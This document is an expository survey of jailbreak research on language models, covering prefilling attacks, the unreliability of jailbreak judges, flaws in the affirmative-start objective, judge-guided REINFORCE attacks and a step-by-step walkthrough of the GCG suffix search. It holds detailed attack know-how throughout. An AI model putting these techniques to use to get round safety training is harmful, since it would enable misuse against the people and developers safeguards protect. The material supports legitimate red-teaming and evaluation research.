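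Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this claim under the idealised assumption that each later token has a probability above 1 − ε. The rate at which training can change the predictions at those positions is then below C√(2ε), where C limits how quickly the model's internal scores can change. This bound approaches zero as ε does. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the bound equals C and adds no restriction. They accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, partly because language usually offers several ways to say the same thing. The theorem therefore helps explain why early tokens dominate, but it cannot show by how much in a real model.

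*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason to expect a stronger training signal at the start of a reply. Later tokens depend on the early ones, so the parts of the model that affect early tokens receive corrections from many terms of the loss.

Training also ties refusals to the start of the model's turn. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the special tokens that mark this point into the middle of harmful replies, and well-trained models often began to refuse again. Those models could still recognise the harmful text, but they rarely used that ability once a reply was under way.

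Lyu and colleagues question whether depth is the right way to describe the weakness. They started replies with a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random later point and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma 2 model then produced harmful text more than 75% of the time. The result suggests that models follow the direction of the most recent text, and that an agreeable opening is one case of this. However, an ordinary user of a chat service cannot insert text in the middle of a reply, so a suffix attack still has to change how the reply begins.

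### Newer open models

Researchers still describe safety training as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) does, but for ordinary models it cites the 2024 work of Qi and colleagues. Repeating their KL comparison requires the weights of both the base and trained models, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from prefilling.

Zhang and colleagues tested prefilling on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues created to test GCG. Without prefilling, the models refused nearly every request. With 25 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, refusal rates fell below 10%, including for gpt-oss, the open models OpenAI released in August 2025. Refusals fell more slowly for the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, but it refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 tokens.

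These figures probably overstate how often harmful text followed, because Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot". A model that drifted into vague or harmless text without using one of those phrases would count as not having refused.

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply as strongly helpful for the harmful request. They tried 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, on 50 open models and 179 requests. For nearly all of the large recent models, at least one opening worked on close to 100% of the requests. For the most resistant of these, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the figure was 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the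 same family.

With 115 attempts at each request, some models would have produced a harmful reply even without prefilling. When Struppek and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 the same number of times without it, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The other large models refused more consistently without prefilling, so their results are better evidence that prefilling caused the harmful replies.

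In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) wrote a short passage that sounded like a model starting to work on the request, then placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Across 32 open models, the passage raised the average attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points in the user's message and by 35 to 41 points in the reply. Since the words were identical, the difference must come from their position relative to the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. A suffix attack can only add text to the user's message, where the passage had less effect, which helps explain why it needs a search.

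### Commercial models

The results for commercial models are more mixed. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on models available at the end of 2025, again using AdvBench.

| Model | Attack success rate with no attack | With a chosen opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
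| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

A low figure can have causes other than resistance by the model itself. Some services let users prefill a reply, but others may treat the same text as an earlier message and start a new reply after it. GPT-5.2's unchanged score could be due to either the model or the interface. Grok 4.1 Fast had a separate safety mechanism that returned errors.

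Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is more informative because its service did support prefilling. It seems to conflict with the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4, but the tests differed. Zhang and colleagues prefilled 100 tokens of an actual harmful answer and counted missing refusals, whereas Li and colleagues prefilled a few sentences of apparent reasoning and counted harmful replies. A model could easily do well on the second test and badly on the first.

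Outsiders can no longer run either test on the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to enforce formats and skip preambles. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. Removing prefilling stops attackers from writing the opening themselves, but it does not show what the model would do if a suffix made that opening likely.

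### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write reasoning before their final reply. This could weaken the affirmative-start argument, because a model that begins by complying can still switch to refusing before it gives that reply.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that four open reasoning models rarely did so. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. Given one refusal and one compliant reply, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

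They also cut off the reasoning after its first 20% and sampled several final replies from that point. If q is the share of those replies that refuse, 4q(1 − q) measures how unsettled the outcome is, from 0 when all the replies agree to 1 when they split evenly. This measure averaged below 0.2, about the value when 19 of 20 replies agree. Most apparent reversals later in the reasoning came when the outcome was already settled.

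Early commitment therefore persists in reasoning models, but the opening words may not be its cause. A classifier that saw only the text of the first token did little better than chance in most cases. The useful information appeared in the model's internal state towards the end of the prompt, before the reply began. An optimised suffix is part of the prompt, so it could change that state directly. An agreeable opening would then partly be a sign that the attack had already worked.

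Reasoning can still help protect a model when an attacker forces a harmful opening. Li and colleagues found that, even with their strongest prefilled opening, gpt-oss-120b gave no harmful replies to AdvBench when it reasoned at length, but it gave them 35.2% of the time when it answered quickly. Struppek and colleagues also found the model fairly resistant to openings placed in its reasoning, which succeeded on 25% of requests across all the openings they tried. Without any reasoning, attacks succeeded on at least 99%. Other reasoning models often produced harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final reply. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful material was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

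Plain agreement is now one of the weaker ways to open a reply. Across six recent models, Struppek and colleagues found that opening with a general offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, even though success with any one of five versions counted. An agreement that named the request succeeded on 47.1%, which supports repeating the request in GCG's target prefix. Even with this kind of opening, which GCG tries to make likely, more than half of the requests did not produce a harmful answer that was strongly helpful.

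## When an affirmative start does not lead to a harmful answer

A low loss means only that the model is likely to produce the target prefix, so researchers give the finished reply to a judge. The judge can mistakenly count a useless reply as a success. A published success rate therefore depends on both how well a low loss predicts a harmful reply and how accurately the judge identifies one.

### How researchers judge a reply

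The simplest automatic judge searches a reply for refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it finds none, even if the reply is a joke or nonsense. Researchers usually check automatic judges against human labels. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 work on attacks and defences, three experts labelled each reply, with 95% agreement. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. A judge listed as "GCG", presumably the refusal-phrase list used with that attack, matched it about 80% of the time and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless replies as harmful.

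Labelling thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so most papers use a language model as the judge. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, tested three common ones:

- HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks, comes with a version of Llama 2 13B that its developers fine-tuned to label replies.
- JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark, gives Llama 3 70B written instructions for judging.
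- StrongREJECT uses a small fine-tuned Gemma model to score each reply from 0 to 1, and researchers choose the score above which a reply counts as harmful.

### Testing the judges

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on four models with 50 harmful requests and labelled the 800 replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply agreed to the request, was complete, and was faithful, meaning on-topic, detailed and realistic. This standard is stricter than checking only that the model did not refuse.

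All three automatic judges overestimated success, especially on newer models. On Gemma 2, people counted 10% of the attacks as successful, but the highest automatic estimate was nearly 40%. The table gives the percentage of replies on which each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5 | 84.5 | 92.5 | 76.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
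| StrongREJECT | 94.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| New judge by Zhu and colleagues | 94.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 86.0 |

The judges never classified a direct refusal as a success, but they made errors on replies that opened with agreement and then failed to give a harmful answer. In one case, a model answered a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice on seeds and watering. All three judges labelled the reply unsafe, and StrongREJECT scored it 0.93 out of 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had worked mainly with replies from older models, which usually either refused or complied.

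The comparison favours two of the judges, because Zhu and colleagues chose the StrongREJECT threshold that worked best on these same 800 replies and designed their own judge to correct the faults they had seen in the others.

A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that are harmful, its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. False positives inflate the measured success rate most when few attacks succeed. If 10 of 100 replies are harmful, and a judge flags all 10 along with 30 of the 90 harmless ones, the measured success rate is 40% instead of 10%, and the judge's precision is 25%.

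Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled for HarmBench, 45% of them as harmful. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short grading instruction. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
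|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same replies could therefore give a success rate of 3% or 53%. Gao did not tune the wording of the instructions, so the general-purpose models might have done better with different ones.

Gao proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure, but the method doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed. Precision also varies with the share of replies that are harmful. The classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in this set. If its error rates stayed the same but only 10% of replies were harmful, its precision would be about 40%, and multiplying by the 84% precision from this set would correct far too little. Gao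 recommends measuring precision on a labelled sample from the study being corrected.

Researchers have not found one judge that is best in every test. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* adopted HarmBench's judge after it agreed best with people in a small test, although StrongREJECT did better on average in Zhu and colleagues' test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because it had the fewest false positives of the judges compared. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT-based judge made fewer such errors there but agreed poorly with people on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models.

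Some disagreement comes from different definitions of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts replies that people labelled "partially successful" as successes when it tests yes-or-no judges. Zhu and colleagues would count many incomplete replies as failures.

### Why a low loss can miss the goal

An ideal objective would cover every harmful reply, however it was worded. With x for the request, q for the suffix and H for the set of all replies that answer the request harmfully, Zhu and colleagues write this ideal as:

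minimise −log Σ p(y | x, q), summed over every reply y in H

Nobody can calculate this sum, because H contains too many replies. The affirmative-start objective instead uses the probability of the target prefix, which equals the total probability of all replies that begin with it. Some of these replies are harmless, and many harmful replies begin differently.

In a hypothetical example, a search is choosing between two suffixes to add to the request for a limerick about a teapot. The first four rows give the probability of each kind of reply.

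| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Target prefix, then the limerick | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Target prefix, then something else | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Different opening, then the limerick | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Different opening, no limerick | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the target prefix | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Total probability of a limerick | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The search would choose A because it has the lower loss, although B produces a limerick seven times as often. Suffix A gets credit for replies that open correctly and then fail, which Zhu and colleagues call misspecification because the objective rewards something other than what the attacker wants. Suffix B gets no credit for limericks that open in another way, which they call overconstraint because the objective includes particular words that success does not require.

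### How GCG's attempts fail

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG on real models with the usual target prefix and a 20-token suffix, then sorted the replies using their own judge. Some replies were incomplete, stopping after the opening or turning into a refusal. Others were unfaithful, continuing past the opening but avoiding the request, for instance by mocking it or moving it into a game.

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
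|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The attack has similar success rates on Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but for different reasons. The search usually failed to prevent a refusal on Llama 2, whereas on Gemma 2 it almost always prevented one but the model rarely went on to give a useful answer. A better search might help with Llama 2, but it would do little for Gemma 2 unless the objective also changed.

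Two further tests support this reading. When Zhu and colleagues grouped the attacks by final loss, those with a lower loss drew fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They also prefilled the reply with the target prefix, which is the opening the search is meant to produce. This eliminated direct refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG.

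Lengthening the suffix to 40 tokens also lowered the final loss. The success rate on Llama 2 doubled to 26.1%, but on the other three models it stayed between 9.5% and 16.5%.

The prefilling results suggest that safety training may affect more than the first few tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to recover after this familiar affirmative opening, but this is a guess because they did not have access to the training data.

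Overconstraint is easiest to see in Llama 3, which tends to begin its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened the target from "Sure, here is" to "Here is", GCG reached a consistently lower loss. The attack's success stayed the same or improved slightly, so the fixed wording made the search harder but did not cause most of the failures.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, measured the cost of the fixed wording by comparing two losses:

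excess loss = loss on the target wording − loss on the wording the model actually uses

Suppose a model now opens with "Here's a limerick about a teapot" with probability 0.4 and with "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot" with probability 0.05. The losses are 0.92 and 3.00. The attack already works, but the search continues to reduce the second loss because it is 2.08 higher than the first.

On Llama 3 8B, the loss on GCG's target stayed well above the model's normal range even after a successful search. Yang and colleagues had measured that range, 0.04 to 0.24, on the first ten tokens of the model's own answers to harmless requests. They found a second unnecessary constraint in the later words of the target, where a different line break or an extra adjective raises the loss without making the reply any less harmful.

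They then changed the objective to remove these demands. On Llama 3 8B, removing only the demand for unnatural wording raised success from 31.5% to 51.0%, and removing both demands raised it to 85.2%. Relaxing only the demand on the later words gave 25.8%, which is not clearly different from 31.5% because the original method's results varied widely between runs. On Llama 2 7B, success rose from 50.8% to 81.7% without the demand for unnatural wording and to 77.8% without either demand. The demand for unnatural wording was therefore the main obstacle on both models, although the later words also mattered on Llama 3.

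### Fitting the opening to the model

Zhu and colleagues addressed both faults by replacing the fixed phrase with openings suited to each model and request. In one version, the search could aim for any of several openings. The search algorithm stayed the same, so the change in success measures the effect of the new objective.

The paper's abstract reports that success on Llama 3 rose from 14% to 80%, while its introduction also gives a rise from 16% to 70%. The first result comes from an experiment in which GCG optimised the whole 40-token prompt, and the second from one in which it optimised only a 40-token suffix after the request.

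When GCG generated the whole prompt, the new openings raised the success rate from 42.1% to 72.6% on Llama 2, from 47.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3.1 and from 7.4% to 51.2% on Gemma 2. They did not fully remove misspecification, since 36.9% of the Gemma 2 replies were still unfaithful.

Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to help choose the openings and to score the results, which could have exaggerated the gain. Scores on Llama 3 also rose sharply under the other judges, from 14.5% to 84.2% with StrongREJECT, from 27.8% to 82.2% with HarmBench and from 38.0% to 82.2% with JailbreakBench. The improvement is therefore real, but it ranges from about twofold to nearly sixfold because the judges' starting scores differ.

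Success rate is also a poor measure of how harmful the replies are. Zhu and colleagues used another model to compare each reply with one from a model without safety training. Replies obtained with the original objective won about 10% of these comparisons, and those obtained with the new objective won 30% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues add that no reply contained materially harmful information that was unavailable on the internet.

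### Optimising a judge's score

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, removed the dependence on one opening by having a judge score replies during the search. Their objective is the average score over the replies that the model might give:

maximise E[R(y, x)] = Σ p(y | x, q) × R(y, x)

Here R is the judge's score from 0 to 1 for reply y to request x, and the sum covers all possible replies. If the score equals the probability that a reply is harmful, the sum is the probability of getting a harmful reply. In the limerick example, any limerick scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Suffix A then gets 0.10 and suffix B gets 0.70, so the search now ranks B above A.

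This sum also has too many terms to calculate, but REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992, can estimate its gradient. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p, so:

∇ Σ p(y | x, q) R(y, x) = Σ p(y | x, q) × R(y, x) × ∇ log p(y | x, q)

The right-hand side is an average over replies, so the attacker can estimate it by collecting a few replies, scoring them, and weighting the gradient of each one's log-probability by its score. Geisler and colleagues subtract the average score of the other replies from each reply's score, so the search makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely.

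The affirmative-start objective is a special case of this method. Suppose the attacker uses the target prefix as the only reply, instead of sampling from the model, and gives it a score of 1. The average then reduces to ∇ log p(target prefix | x, q), which is the gradient of GCG's usual loss with the sign reversed. It is a biased estimate of the full average because it does not account for what the model would write or whether that would be harmful. The estimate that Geisler and colleagues use is also biased, since they choose some of the replies deliberately to save computation, but it depends on the model's behaviour.

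They tested both objectives on 200 HarmBench requests, using two search methods. One of these, projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts blends of tokens and then converts them into real tokens. The HarmBench judge scored one reply to each request.

| Model | GCG, affirmative start | GCG, judge's score | PGD, affirmative start | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
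| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

With a better objective, GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 and rose by three-quarters on Llama 2. PGD improved only slightly on Llama 2, so the better objective did not make up for every weakness in the search.

Scoring replies makes each step slower. On Llama 3, ordinary GCG took about 1.3 seconds per step, while the new version took 2.6 to 13.2 seconds, depending on how long and harmful the replies were. The new objective still did better on Llama 3 for most computing times, so the extra computation does not explain the whole gain.

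In one ordinary GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, the target prefix had a probability above 60%, but the model completed the reply harmlessly, in a tone that almost seemed mocking. Some successful attacks with the new objective produced replies that refused in the first sentence and then answered. The affirmative-start objective would have steered the search away from such replies.

### Whether the attack exploits its judge

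A search guided by a judge may end up producing replies that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. Geisler and colleagues accept that their attack inherits its judge's shortcomings, but say that a random sample of successful attacks showed no systematic problem and that the attack should improve as judges do.

Their main GCG results cannot answer the question, because the same HarmBench judge guided the search and scored the final replies. The PGD experiments are more informative, because a judge built on Mistral 7B guided the search and the usual judge, built on Llama 2 13B, scored the replies. The table compares the two judges' verdicts on replies of up to 128 tokens.

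| Model and objective | Success by the search judge | Success by the test judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B, affirmative start | 66% | 58% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, judge's score | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, affirmative start | 52% | 54% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, judge's score | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, affirmative start | 59% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B, judge's score | 60% | 48% |

The judges disagreed much more about attacks that had optimised a judge's score, which suggests that some of the apparent gain was specific to the search judge. On both Gemma models, much of the gain remained under the test judge. On Llama 3, the new objective did worse than the old one according to the test judge, although it led by 69% to 57% when replies could run to 512 tokens. The two judges could share some errors, so agreement between them would not prove that a reply was harmful.

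*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check the results of both kinds of attack. People rated more than 6,000 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study then tested four other judges on a set of 2,746 replies, half of which people had rated harmful. Many of the judges performed close to chance. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

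JailJudge, one of the other judges, was particularly inaccurate on the attack that optimises a judge's score. Given one harmful and one harmless reply that Llama 3.1 8B had produced under ordinary GCG, it scored the harmful one higher 64% of the time. Under the judge-guided version, it did so 48% of the time, slightly below chance. This supports the objection, although the evidence comes from one judge and one model.

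These results look far worse than the 76% to 95% agreement in the test by Zhu and colleagues, but the samples differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that every judge gets right. Its accuracy figures therefore apply to difficult cases, not to a typical mix of replies. The paper also leaves unclear how often StrongREJECT itself was wrong, because the stated counts imply that people rated 22% of the flagged replies harmful, while the percentage printed beside them is 78%.

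Adding more judges may not solve the problem. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

### What changes as the search runs

*TACS* (Xiao, 2026) measured the loss and attack success during a 500-step GCG search on Llama 3 8B. The loss fell steadily, but success stayed low for a long time and then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350, further reductions in the loss brought little or no extra success. If the loss tracked harm closely, success would have risen steadily as the loss fell.

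In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled many replies at each stage of a search and scored them with StrongREJECT. The scores formed up to three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. In GCG attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of refusals fell as the search ran, but the share of seriously harmful answers among the remaining replies hardly changed.

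Beyer and colleagues found very similar curves for objectives that reward only agreement and for the method of Geisler and colleagues, which rewards harm. They could not explain the similarity. An objective that rewards only agreement does not steer the search towards making compliant answers more harmful. That could explain the pattern for those objectives, but not for the method of Geisler and colleagues.

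*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that human ratings of the harmfulness of flagged replies stayed largely flat during the search. The search may still have made refusals less common, but a sample of flagged replies cannot show that change. Together, the two studies suggest that optimisation makes a model refuse less often, while the content of its answers depends mostly on the model and the request.

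The affirmative phrase may not be necessary for this effect. Beyer and colleagues tried an objective with no target phrase and sampled 50 replies to each request, counting an attack as successful if any reply was harmful. After 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 79% for the affirmative-start objective. With only one reply per request, it succeeded on 29%, compared with 37% for the affirmative-start objective.

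The number of replies tested per request can also change which model looks safer. Under ordinary GCG, with one reply per request, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful reply to 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 37%. With 50 replies per request, the figures were 87% and 79%. Testing only one reply can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against a user who keeps trying.

Judging an attack by the worst of many replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a real case in Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes the spelling of a request and may try thousands of versions. On Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after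 correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

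## Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

Greedy coordinate gradient searches for a suffix that lowers the affirmative-start loss. A coordinate is one token position in the suffix, and the search is greedy because each step takes the best change it has found without looking ahead. Zou and colleagues built the method from existing parts, including HotFlip's ranking of swaps and AutoPrompt's exact check, and credited its success to how they combined these parts.

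### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a request, a target prefix and a suffix of arbitrary tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks. In the 2023 experiments the suffix had 20 tokens. Each step of the search then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the request, the suffix and the target prefix to get the loss, then work back through the model to get the gradient. For every suffix position, the gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary.
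2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. These are the replacements that should lower the loss most.
3. Make 512 candidate suffixes. Each one is a copy of the current suffix with a single token changed. The search picks the position at random and then picks the new token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate to measure its exact loss.
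5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current suffix, and return to the first step.

Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times.

GCG doesn't need to subtract the old token's gradient entry, as HotFlip does. That entry is the same for every replacement at a given position, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking, and GCG only compares estimates within a position.

With 20 positions and 256 tokens at each, the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps. The 512 candidates are a random tenth of these, or about 26 per position, including a few duplicates. The published algorithm adopts the best candidate without comparing it with the current suffix, so the loss rises if all 512 are worse.

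The tokens must also stay the same when they are converted to text and back. An attacker on a chat service submits text, and the service may split it into different tokens from those the search chose. For example, a search might put "tea" and "pot" side by side, but the service could tokenise the text as the single token "teapot". *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that nanoGCG, a public implementation, checks for this on the suffix alone, so it misses tokens that merge across the boundary between the suffix and the rest of the prompt. A suffix can then appear to work during the search but behave differently when submitted as text.

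### Why the gradient only shortlists

Like HotFlip, GCG ranks swaps as if the loss changed at a constant rate between the old token and the new one. In a large network the rate varies, so a swap that looks good from the gradient at the old token can still raise the loss.

Suppose a user again asks for a limerick about a teapot, and the loss on the target prefix "Sure, here" is 4.24. The suffix has six tokens, and the search compares three swaps.

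| Swap | Position | Estimated change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.2 | 3.04 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | −0.9 | 3.34 | 3.6 |
| C | 6 | −0.5 | 3.74 | 4.0 |

HotFlip's greedy search would apply swap A, which has the best estimate, and the loss would go up. GCG measures the actual loss for all three swaps and keeps B. The probability that the reply opens with "Sure, here" rises from about 1.4% to 2.7%, which is still small, so the search needs many more steps. Each step needs a new gradient, because swap C would have helped the original suffix but may do nothing or raise the loss once B is in place.

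All three estimates in the example are too optimistic, but two have the right sign. Estimates this inaccurate are not good enough to choose a swap, but they can still be good enough to shortlist candidates. Zou and colleagues call the gradients "highly noisy" and give the same reason for measuring candidates exactly.

### What a run costs

GCG measures 512 single-token swaps per step. An exhaustive search would measure all of the roughly 640,000 swaps available with Llama 2's vocabulary, which would take 1,250 times as many runs of the model. Zou and colleagues found that exhaustive greedy search usually performs well but takes too much computation to be practical in most settings.

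The gradient is cheap by comparison. Each step needs one backward pass, and nearly all the computation goes into measuring the candidates.

Newer models have larger vocabularies. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 3 models, so a 20-token suffix has about 5.2 million possible single-token swaps. Shortlists of the original size would cover 0.1% of them, compared with 0.8% for Llama 2.

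Published running times vary with the hardware and the number of steps. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports an average of about 10 minutes per request on Llama-2-7B. Cakar and colleagues needed 81 minutes for a GCG run. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) ran GCG on 100 requests one at a time, which took about 64 hours on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. All their prefilling experiments, on three models, together took about 7 hours.

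Anyone who has the weights needed for GCG can also prefill the reply, which requires no search. GCG therefore takes much more computation than prefilling to get a harmful answer from an open model. It is still useful for testing how a model responds to hostile input in the user's message, and for producing suffixes to try on models that do not allow prefilling.

### The difference from AutoPrompt

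AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per step, whereas GCG tests them throughout the suffix.

In the teapot example, an AutoPrompt step at position 6 could have found swap C, which lowers the loss to 4.0, but not swap B. A step at position 2 could have tried only A and any other replacements for that token. AutoPrompt can return to position 5 later, but a step makes little progress if its chosen position has no good replacement.

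Zou and colleagues gave GCG and AutoPrompt 512 candidates each per step, so the two methods used about the same amount of computation. They described GCG's change to AutoPrompt as seemingly minor and its effect as surprisingly large. When the goal was to make Vicuna-7B produce an exact string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%.

Although the two methods used equal batch sizes, AutoPrompt had fewer distinct candidates to test. It chose from a shortlist of 256 tokens at a single position, so at least half of a batch of 512 would have been repeats. Some of GCG's advantage may therefore come from testing more distinct candidates, as well as from spreading them across positions.

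GCG also outperformed AutoPrompt in a later comparison. *Claudini* (2026) gave both methods the same computing budget and used random tokens as targets, so neither could exploit a meaningful phrase. Across five models, the average loss was 4.43 for GCG and 9.24 for AutoPrompt.

### AdvBench

Existing benchmarks in 2023 tested attacks on tasks such as sentiment analysis, so Zou and colleagues made their own, AdvBench. It has two parts:

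- **Harmful strings** are 500 pieces of text, averaging 16 tokens, that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly.
- **Harmful behaviours** are 500 instructions, such as a request for help with a crime. The attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which may take a person to decide.

Both parts cover the same themes, including threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. Zou and colleagues chose material that most developers were already trying to prevent, and said they did not intend the list to settle what a model should be allowed to write.

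The behaviours became a standard test set, used in most later studies of GCG. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis count 520 in the version they used, each with a target prefix made by rewording the instruction. *Mask-GCG* (2025) cites problems with the set's quality and redundancy as a reason for using only a random sample of 50. When many requests are near-copies, a success rate over 100 of them reflects fewer than 100 independent tests.

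### The white-box results of 2023

Zou and colleagues attacked two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviours. They ran a separate search for each string and each behaviour, with 20 free tokens and 500 steps. The free tokens made up the user's entire message in the string searches and followed the request as a suffix in the behaviour searches.

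They compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with PEZ and GBDA, two methods that adjust continuous stand-ins for tokens. The table gives attack success rates.

| Method | Vicuna, strings | Vicuna, behaviours | Llama 2, strings | Llama 2, behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between GCG and AutoPrompt is much larger on the strings than on the behaviours. On Vicuna, it is 63 points on strings and 4 on behaviours. On Llama 2, it is 54 points on strings and 11 on behaviours. With 100 behaviours, a gap of 11 points could be partly chance.

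Strings test an optimiser harder than behaviours do because every token has to be right. An optimiser that got each token right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a 16-token string only 44% of the time. For a behaviour, the search only has to start the reply, and the model may supply the rest. The search can even succeed without producing the target prefix, since any compliant answer counts. A model with weak safety training, such as Vicuna, may comply after a fairly poor search.

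The string results also don't require a judge, because a computer can check whether two strings match. They measure how well the search lowers its loss, regardless of whether a low loss leads to harm. The methods rank in the same order by final loss on the strings as by success rate. On Llama 2, the average loss was 0.3 for GCG, 0.9 for AutoPrompt, 4.5 for PEZ and 5.0 for GBDA.

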